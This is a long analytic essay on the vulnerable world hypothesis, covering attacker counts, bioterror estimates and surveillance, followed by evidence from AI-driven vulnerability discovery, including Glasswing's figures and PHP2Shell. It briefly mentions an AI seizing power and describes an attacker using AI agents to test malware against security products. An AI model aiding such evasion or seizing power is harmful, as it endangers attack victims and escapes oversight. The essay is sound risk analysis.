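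Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", supposes that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might then have asked other physicists not to publish related work, but he could hardly have persuaded them without revealing the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been hopeless. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

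The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
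- People and states have widely varying motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of today's eight billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of world population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic countermeasures, and the loss of a billion people seems enough to raise that question. He claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

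Of the dangers he discusses, the one relevant to wide access is what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. Others, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, have little to do with access. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much harm an attack would do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions after one release, civilisation would probably not last long, because only one team would have to succeed. AI could therefore create this kind of vulnerability without putting such an attack within everyone's reach.

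Bostrom allows that affordable protection may arrive later and close a vulnerability, though in some cases it may never arrive. His hypothesis is therefore compatible with a temporary advantage for attackers, provided it lasts long enough for someone to use it.

### Counting the attackers

A short calculation shows how wide access changes the defender's task. Let M be the number of people capable of an attack, w the share of them who attempt it in a given year, and s the share of attempts that succeed in spite of the defences. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

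M · w · s

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 1 − e^(−M·w·s). The table uses illustrative values of one in a million for w and 0.1 for s.

| Capable people (M) | Attempts a year | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Success rate that holds the chance near 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | Any: the chance stays below 1% even if all attempts succeed |
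| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 | 63% | 0.001 |

A defence that stops nine attempts in ten is more than adequate when there are a thousand capable people, but it fails in most years when there are ten million. Defenders would then have to stop 999 attempts in every thousand to bring the yearly chance of failure down to about 1%, and even then the chance of at least one failure over a decade would be nearly 10%.

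No single safeguard has to be that good. Three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of the attempts reaching them would together let through one attempt in a thousand. But safeguards are unlikely to be fully independent, because an attacker who gets past one is probably better than average at getting past the next. Defenders can also reduce M or w, and a tenfold cut in either lowers the expected number of successes as much as a tenfold cut in s.

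*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a similar model to estimate how long a technological civilisation survives. The chance of lasting y years is (1 − P)^(E·y), where E is the number of actors able to end civilisation and P is the yearly probability that each of them does. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E·P). With ten thousand such actors and a P of one in ten million, the median is 700 years, but the chance of disaster reaches 1% after ten years. If widening access makes E grow by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

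To gauge how large E could become, Sotos searched a database of medical research and found about 180,000 names that each appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He acknowledges that far fewer people were engineering organisms. The figure is a count of skilled people who might gain the ability from some new technique, and it does not show that any of them has it now.

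Both calculations treat attackers as independent, with fixed probabilities. Real attackers imitate one another, and governments tighten security after an attack, so successes would probably come in clusters with quieter periods between them.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Its central estimate is that about 89,000 people could currently engineer such a virus and overcome the practical obstacles. Righetti then considers a future AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps with planning. In this scenario, the number of capable people rises to 981,000, and the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises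 from 0.15% to about 1%.

The ranges around these estimates are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI system and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% and 0.6%. A reader could accept the method and still doubt that the risk is rising as much as the central estimates imply.

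In Righetti's estimates, the number of capable people grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups considered less likely to attack. The estimated share of people willing to attack in a given year, without the AI system, runs from 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience down to 0.01 per million for the least qualified group, all below the one in a million used in the table. The central estimate of deaths in an epidemic is 2.5 million, roughly one five-hundredth of Bostrom's threshold. On these numbers, wide access would be a grave public danger, but it would not make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely".

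### Whether technology has favoured attackers before

Maxwell Tabarrok raises a historical objection to the first premise, that some attacks are much cheaper than defence. He argues that the offence-defence balance has rarely changed much, even during technological revolutions. Deaths in war as a share of world population show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although weapons advanced from swords to aircraft. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, and attackers have not overrun the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively explains this stability by noting that attackers also have to defend. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers need to secure their own machines.

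O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offence and defence, which is specific to each pair of opponents. A strong defence can raise the number of deaths by prolonging a war, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better guide. Over the long run, the most powerful states have come to control far more land, and four countries now hold about 30% of the world's total.

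O'Keefe also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough. If a stronger state wipes out a people, they gain nothing when the balance later recovers. Most of the essay is about an AI system that seizes power for itself, but this point applies equally to human misuse. Even if attack and defence stay balanced on average over the long run, a single attack can do enormous damage during a few years when attackers are ahead.

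The worst wars have also become deadlier. By O'Keefe's reading of the same data, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, and several in each century since have done so. A reader commenting on the essay attributes this instead to wars involving more of the world at once. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the country's population, but it barely affected the global death rate. This correction seems fair, and it doesn't affect O'Keefe's other points.

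Tabarrok's explanation works better for states than for these attackers, since somebody who releases a pathogen and does not expect to survive has no territory to hold. The evidence from sequencing is also limited, because cheaper genome reading lowers only one of the many obstacles a biological attacker might face. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. If that is right, the rarity of past attacks is weak evidence about what would happen once those limits fell. However, that rarity cannot confirm the explanation, because a shortage of willing attackers would also have made attacks rare.

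Defenders also adapt. Long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot at a president, and bodyguards responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. People will pay more to protect a more valuable target, so a cheap new weapon often leads to higher spending on security rather than more deaths. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume better weapons but unchanged defences. But defenders can only adapt if an adequate defence exists and somebody pays for it in time, and no one person or agency pays to protect everybody's indoor air the way a government pays for a president's security service.

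People have warned for years that guns, bombs, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's article, the economist Robin Hanson says he has seen no data series showing this trend and asks for data. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than one person could 2,000 years earlier. That looks too strong, given what firearms and explosives can do. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle offer similar theoretical lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

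Anyone who says that small groups are already becoming more destructive ought to meet Hanson's demand. Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on such a trend, since in the easy-nukes world the data would have looked reassuring until the discovery. That also makes the hypothesis very hard to test. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that it concerns all possible future technologies, so no ordinary observation could settle it, though knowledge about the world can make it more or less plausible.

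Nielsen takes it seriously partly because experts have misjudged such things before. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, and suggests that many technology enthusiasts simply assume it. In its simple form, the hypothesis holds that technologies that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even without stronger policing or world government.

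He also observes that the danger of a technology depends on its environment. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and whether a microbe can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. The argument's first premise can therefore be true of an attack in one decade and false of the same attack in another.

### Willingness and competence

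Advanced technical skills are rare among people with a grievance, and most people who have such skills do not want to kill strangers. The argument depends as much on how often the skills and the desire to kill occur in the same person as on how many people have the skills.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. But they also think an attack on that scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group, whose members must share a motive. They find few ideologies that could provide that motive. Some groups believe a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin, and some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease. Philosophers have also described a form of utilitarianism that would end suffering by ending life, but Kallenborn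 and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and some money. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes. Its best-known attack, with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that such groups' ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or global collapse in the near to medium term. This is somewhat reassuring, but Bostrom's threshold is lower than theirs. An AI system that could replace skilled colleagues would also weaken the protection they describe, because a lone attacker would no longer have to find people who shared the same beliefs.

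Few terrorists would want to start an epidemic. Righetti notes that most do not try to kill as many people as possible, and that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A contagious disease might kill an organisation's own supporters. Lone attackers may care less about that, since they have fewer supporters to lose.

If the capable people in the table were only a tenth as willing as assumed, ten million of them would produce 0.1 expected successes a year, and the yearly chance of at least one success would fall from 63% to 9.5%. That is a large improvement but still far from safe. The literature that Righetti reviews supports some reduction of this kind, since many lone attackers are incompetent and make elementary mistakes.

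But skill can also make people more willing to attempt an attack. Righetti treats trained biologists as ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, partly because they know the option exists and partly because people are more inclined to try something they expect to work. The main suspect in the 2001 letter attacks in the United States was a researcher who specialised in the agent used. The same reasoning applies to people who gain skill from AI, and the report's AI scenario doubles the willingness of science graduates. AI could therefore raise willingness (w) as well as the number of capable people (M), and a calculation that changes only M would then understate the risk.

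The number of difficult steps in an attack affects who is likely to carry it out. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* models an attack as a chain of steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. When the chain is long, a successful attack probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. An AI system that removed several steps would therefore matter much more to the argument than one that helped with a single step.

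Until that happens, focusing on lone attackers may be a mistake. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a warning by Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and organised groups dangerously under-examined. States already have laboratories and trained staff, so the spread of AI changes their abilities less than those of lone attackers, and they are also easier to deter.

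Willingness can also change over time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, because totalitarian rule creates part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are, but if repression does make people want mass harm, a policy that relies on repression could increase w while reducing s.

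Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, w, might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, even though it would halve the expected number of successes. His estimate is low because he does not know how destructive or how easy a future technology would be. Halving the expected number of successes would make almost no difference if that number were 100 a year, and would remove half of an already small risk if it were 0.01. The reduction matters most between these extremes, in a narrow part of a range that spans several powers of ten. For a particular technology whose M and s are roughly known, reducing w could be much more worthwhile.

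### Stopping people beforehand

The fourth premise is true as worded, because no government can deter or catch everyone. Threats of punishment do little to deter someone who is ready to die, even if capture is certain. Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap, since other researchers can rediscover what one conceals. Restricting materials works well for some threats but fails when the ingredients are already widely available.

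Biology differs from easy nukes on this last point, because the materials and skills it requires are much scarcer than glass and batteries. Lone attackers also often give themselves away. Righetti cites studies in which 21% to 76% of them revealed something about their plans. The range is wide partly because the researchers counted different things as revealing. Stopping half or three quarters of attackers would not satisfy Bostrom, but it could make a real difference if only a few hundred thousand people were capable of an attack.

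Defenders can also act after an attack has begun, but Sotos stresses that they must both invent a remedy and get it to people before the disease takes hold, and that leaders must decide in time to use it.

### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom argues that if the world were vulnerable, the only general remedy would be to leave the semi-anarchic condition. States would need to be able to intercept almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, and some form of global governance would have to make every state do this. A single state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, could become a haven for attackers even if it were otherwise well governed.

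The formula shows why he asks for so much. Suppose that five billion adults were capable of a devastating attack and one in a million tried each year. There would be 5,000 attempts a year, and keeping the yearly chance of a success near 1% would require stopping all but two in every million, which ordinary police work could not come close to doing.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" as an example of surveillance that might prevent such attacks. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings as they arrived, and officials would review anything suspicious and could send police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks governments might have to build it in advance, because it would take years to set up, and the warning before a disaster could be as short as a few hours or days.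 Agreement between states could take decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, but they still achieved only limited disarmament.

Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance and world government would bring dangers of their own. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government could fall under the control of a harmful ideology, with no rival state left as an example of an alternative. A future tyrant could switch on even a system kept on standby. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, and argues that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. He concludes that the possibility of a vulnerable world is one reason in favour of such powers, but not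 that their benefits outweigh the dangers.

Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but says almost nothing about its drawbacks, on the ground that people already know them. Hanson replies that there may be new drawbacks to discover too, and that weighing one extreme but unlikely scenario against another is a poor basis for policy. This is a serious problem for the case for the panopticon, because a permanent global tyranny might also count as devastation under any reasonable definition.

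Nielsen is very reluctant to accept the panopticon but does not dismiss surveillance altogether. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and that companies like it have done less harm than he would have predicted. He asks whether it is possible to design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would preserve liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. Most existing systems have little outside oversight, so there is room for improvement, but he does not offer a design.

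Ćirković would intervene earlier, by mapping possible technologies so that governments could identify the dangerous ones before anyone developed them. This would avoid watching whole populations, but it would recreate Szilard's dilemma, because a good map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to make them.

Bostrom recommends starting with more limited measures, including background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter checks on biotechnology customers, outbreak monitoring and improved air filtration. He warns that they would cover only some scenarios and might work only for a time. How much these limits matter depends on how many people can attack. With 300,000 capable people and the other values in the table, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 3%. Measures that together cut this risk by two-thirds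 would bring it to about 1%.

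## Software: flaws are found faster than they are fixed

Software offers the earliest evidence on the argument's first two premises, that some attacks cost far less than the defences against them and that AI puts such attacks within more people's reach. Since the spring of 2026, AI models have found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Defenders got the strongest of these models first, but they have found far more flaws than maintainers have fixed, and the main limit on software defence is now how fast flaws can be fixed.

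### Project Glasswing's counts

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in critical software before attackers could use AI to do the same. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic used Mythos and its other models to search open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

Outsiders can follow only the open-source part. Anthropic (2026) tracks it on a public dashboard, which gives these totals for 2 November 2026. The meanings are based on the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

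| Count | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real flaws |
| Reported | 5,087 | Findings that someone has sent to a project's maintainers |
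| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that the maintainers have answered |
| Patched upstream | 629 | Reported flaws for which the maintainers have released a fix |

"Upstream" refers to the project that writes the software, so the last count does not show whether anyone has installed the fix.

Findings reach maintainers by two routes, so each row is not simply a subset of the one above. The outside firms checked 1,862 of the reported findings before maintainers received them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check, in many cases because maintainers had asked to see everything, and some of these may be false alarms. Many flaws that the firms have confirmed are still unreported, which Anthropic blames on a shortage of people to do the checking and reporting.

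The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. This figure is weak evidence about the other 31,590 candidates, since Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious. The firms also count a flaw as real if somebody else had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to bother fixing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, contains a more informative comparison. By then, reviewers had assessed 1,752 candidates that Mythos rated high or critical in severity. Of these, 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved such a high rating, so the model was better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

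By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. By November, they had patched 12% of a larger total, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had risen from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, so that the maintainers have time to fix it. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most of this period remained. It also thought its count missed some patches that maintainers had released without an announcement, and it conceded that its reports were adding to an "already-overloaded" system. By November, the 90 days had passed for the early reports and no longer explained why so many lacked fixes. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. That estimate is rough, because Anthropic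 has since removed duplicates from its totals. Many other reports were recent in November, so the 12% of flaws patched will probably rise.

Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average necessarily leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. Several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

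Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, and business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had paid staff and did not need to persuade outsiders to act. A small German service has also had a high fix rate in open-source software. Its operator, Cornelißen (2026), reports in *Glasswing* that it sent 120 findings to 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits checking each finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before sending it to maintainers. The sample is small and he has a product to promote, but his explanation fits Anthropic's own account of where delays occur.

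The dashboard leaves out most of what Glasswing found. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. It has not published how many of these flaws the partners fixed. If most partners acted like Mozilla, the public figures make software repair look much worse than it is. Otherwise, some of the world's most important software has a very large backlog of unfixed flaws that outsiders can't see.

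### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, considers the project a disappointment. Its researcher Patrick Garrity writes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 of the 37,966 findings have led to a fix. Between his September and November updates, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

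Both 217 and 629 come from Anthropic's own data. Garrity got 217 by counting the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. As Cornelißen points out, the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report.

Anthropic does not explain why the other 412 patched flaws lack the "fixed" status. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) lists 4,866 ledger entries as reported and 217 as "fixed". Together these come to 5,083, almost exactly the dashboard's total of reports, so the missing 412 are probably among the entries marked as reported, either because nobody has updated them or because their details are still confidential. Garrity suspects that a ledger error inflates this group. The higher figure is the better count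 of released fixes.

Either number divided by 37,966 measures the whole process from search to repair, and even the higher one comes to less than 2%. This percentage shouldn't be used to judge the maintainers, because they cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

Garrity also notes that the ledger's duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic calls a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings, so the rise is not evidence that outsiders found and fixed these flaws first. Garrity had warned in September that this would become more likely the longer findings waited. The duplicates do suggest that repeated searches with similar models often turn up the same flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap between what attackers and defenders find helps the defender, as long as the defender repairs what it finds.

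Another criticism is that the flaws may be of little use to attackers. Garrity has traced 442 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic or Glasswing. Attackers have exploited two of them, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file server called Rejetto. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put his late-September count at two out of 300, so the list has since grown by almost half with no more known exploitation.

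This is mildly reassuring about the flaws that Anthropic publishes, but it is almost no evidence of how often attackers use AI, because criminals who use a model to find a flaw do not register it in a catalogue and credit the model's maker. A low rate of exploitation could mean either that the flaws were trivial, as Garrity suspects, or that defenders fixed them before anyone else learned of them, which was the purpose of the project.

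Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos, which yielded one low-severity flaw. In November curl received 45 reports through OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches a project's code for flaws and the maintainers check the results. Of the 34 reports published so far, curl's developers have rejected 19, accepted six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed nine.

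These reports had not gone through the outside firms, so they do not contradict the 94.2% figure. They show the effect of leaving validation to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that human validation is its bottleneck, which OSS Scanner avoids by passing that work to maintainers. Curl's developers were already struggling with reports from many sources. On Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, they describe themselves as "strained, overloaded" and see no end to the "avalanche". Since late October they have asked people to report anything below high severity in public, to reserve private handling for the most serious cases. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity.

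### Discovery without repair

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for zero-days assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. With a small change, the model can describe a defender who finds flaws but repairs only some of them. The result illustrates how repair affects the balance between attacker and defender, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find x of them by independent searches. On average, the defender has also found a share x/N of the attacker's flaws. If the defender repairs a share r of what it finds, it removes r·x/N of the attacker's flaws, and the attacker is left with

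x · (1 − r·x/N)

usable flaws. When r = 1, this is the original formula. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws. Its last column uses the 12% of reported Glasswing flaws that maintainers had patched by November.

| Flaws each side finds (x) | All repaired (r = 1) | 80% repaired | 50% repaired | 12% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
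| 7 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |

The attacker's stock of usable flaws peaks when x = N/(2r). With full repair, this happens when each side has found half of the flaws. With 80% repair, it happens when each has found about 63%. With 50% repair, the peak comes only when both sides have found every flaw, and with less repair there is no peak. In that case, better discovery tools on both sides always help the attacker, and the defensive phase of offensive-then-defensive scaling never arrives.

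In the model, searching for flaws still helps the defender. If the attacker finds seven flaws whatever the defender does, a defender who also finds seven and repairs half of them cuts the attacker's stock from 7 to 4.6. The defender ends up worse off only because the attacker's tools have improved too.

Treating r as fixed also exaggerates how long the problem must last. Maintainers keep working through old reports, so the share of known flaws they have repaired can rise for years after discovery. The outcome depends on how much damage attackers do in the meantime, and on whether new flaws are found faster than maintainers clear the backlog. Anthropic expects that AI will eventually let developers catch most mistakes before they release a program. Fixing a mistake at that stage takes far less work, because no users have to install the fix. This is probably the best reason to expect attackers'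 advantage in software to be temporary. It applies much more to future code than to the code already running in hospitals and power stations, some of which nobody is paid to maintain.

### Organisations that update late

r can be below one half even when a software maker fixes most of the flaws it knows about. If it fixes 80% of them but only 60% of machines have the fixes, the average machine is protected against 48% of the known flaws.

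The credit rating agency Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. The time varies widely between users. An organisation that updates within a day can be fairly safe from a flaw that threatens slower ones for months. Some organisations wait because they must first test whether the update will break something, some run versions the maker no longer supports, and some do not know they have the software.

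Publishing a patch can leave organisations that update late worse off, because the patch reveals the flaw it fixes and attackers can learn of flaws they hadn't found. In the ten-flaw example, suppose each side finds five flaws and the defender publishes fixes for four of its five. An organisation that installs every fix at once faces three usable flaws on average. If the attacker can exploit every published flaw, an organisation that installs none of the fixes faces an average of seven, made up of the five the attacker found and two it learned about from the patches.

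Few attackers could exploit every published flaw today. But AI can shorten the work of turning a patch into an attack, and Anthropic warned in May that this would make long delays in patching more dangerous. Finding flaws more effectively can therefore protect organisations that patch quickly while endangering those that don't. Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage then depends partly on which organisation the attacker picks.

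Defenders have always had full access to their own systems, and AI makes that access more useful because a model can read all of a company's code, which no affordable team of people could do. AI also helps attackers, who have always been free to choose their targets, by making it easier to scan thousands of organisations for an old version of a program. Large software companies gain mainly from being able to search their own code, while a town council that buys its software from others has little code to search and is mainly harmed by the easier scanning.

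### Why defenders automate less freely

Slow repair would matter less if AI could write and install fixes as fast as it finds flaws. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons.

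The first is that attackers know when they have succeeded. An exploit works or fails, and malicious software contacts its owner or doesn't, so an AI agent can try something, observe the result and try again with no person involved. Defenders seldom get such a clear signal. If nobody breaks in during the month after they add a firewall rule, the rule may have worked, or nobody may have tried.

GAO described a case from June 2026 that closely fits this account. An attacker used several AI agents to run a malware laboratory. The agents collected attack techniques from published security research, tried them against different security products in a test environment and reported the results. Each trial had a simple result because the product either detected the code or missed it.

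Chismon's other reason is that mistakes usually do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all of a company's staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop the company taking orders. The board may see little difference between such an outage and a successful attack, except that an employee can be blamed for the outage. A person therefore has to weigh each important action and answer for it. GAO's experts lean the same way, since one policy option in its report would require a human to authorise consequential cybersecurity actions that an AI system initiates.

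The argument is most convincing for changes to a working network. It is weaker for repairing source code, because developers can get a fairly clear signal by running an exploit against the old and new versions to see whether it still works. They can also test a repair on a private copy before anybody depends on it. But a repair must stop the attack without breaking anything else, and no test covers every program that relies on the code. AI-written repairs can also introduce new flaws. The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode to this effect, and reports that roughly 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced something risky.

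Mistakes by an AI agent can also hurt some attackers. A spy who wants to stay hidden in a network for years can't let an agent act carelessly there, because one noticeable mistake could expose the whole operation. Chismon's contrast fits criminals who attack many targets and don't mind failing at most of them.

He does not claim the imbalance is permanent. Organisations can start by automating low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats, and then automate actions that are predictable, limited in reach and easy to reverse. But he considers the safe use of more autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and warns organisations not to wait for a solution.

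### PHP2Shell

The two PHP flaws that caused alarm in October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, involved all of these difficulties. According to Whittaker, they had been in the language for more than a decade. The delay in fixing them had little to do with finding them, because the PHP project had known about one since its 2024 audit.

The maintainers had seemingly good reasons to hesitate. A fix could break existing programs. Greig also mentions one fix that might have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and another that required changes to so many third-party add-ons that coordinating them seemed impossible. The security team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. The few people who understood that part of PHP well enough had many other duties, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server.

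That last reason no longer applied once the security team Calif had working exploits. PHP had not changed, but a flaw that specialists had sensibly ranked below other work became an emergency because somebody had worked out how to exploit it. This complicates the complaint that many AI findings are too minor to matter. Curl's developers may be right about all the reports they rejected, but a maintainer who dismisses a real flaw as harmless is judging what attackers can do, and better models can make that judgment wrong. Still, a project that treated every harmless-looking flaw as a future emergency would neglect the flaws that are dangerous now.

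People who receive advance warning of a serious flaw normally agree to an embargo, under which they keep quiet until the patch is ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how leaked details of PHP2Shell broke the embargo and forced the PHP Foundation to release its patches and explanation sooner than it had intended. The first attempted attacks had occurred four days before that release. Early warning helps those who must prepare, but each additional recipient could leak it, and leaks matter more when AI can help an attacker turn a hint into an exploit.

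Website operators had to choose between running a vulnerable site and switching it off. On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, according to Greig. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Taking sites offline was disruptive but fast, and it did not depend on automation.

Accounts of the damage are hard to reconcile. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the exploit was "ravaging" servers, while Whittaker judged at the end of October that defenders had largely averted the mass break-ins.

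In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response to this so-called "Black October" had been an overreaction. The known damage was small, but that may be because so many operators acted. A fair test would compare sites that stayed online without the patch with those that closed or updated. The servers that Arghire found running outdated versions might provide such a comparison, though an intruder could go unnoticed in one of them for months.

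PHP2Shell is some evidence against a lasting advantage for attackers, at least when everybody is paying attention. Attackers had a four-day head start on a language used by most of the world's websites, and they apparently achieved little with it. But defenders succeeded through a global emergency effort, which they could not repeat for each of the thousands of flaws on Anthropic's dashboard.

### Attacks so far

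If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, the number of successful attacks should have risen. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin reports that by late September software makers had released patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The figures available since then are consistent with this. Attackers have not used any more of the flaws that Anthropic published, and the feared wave of PHP break-ins was largely averted.

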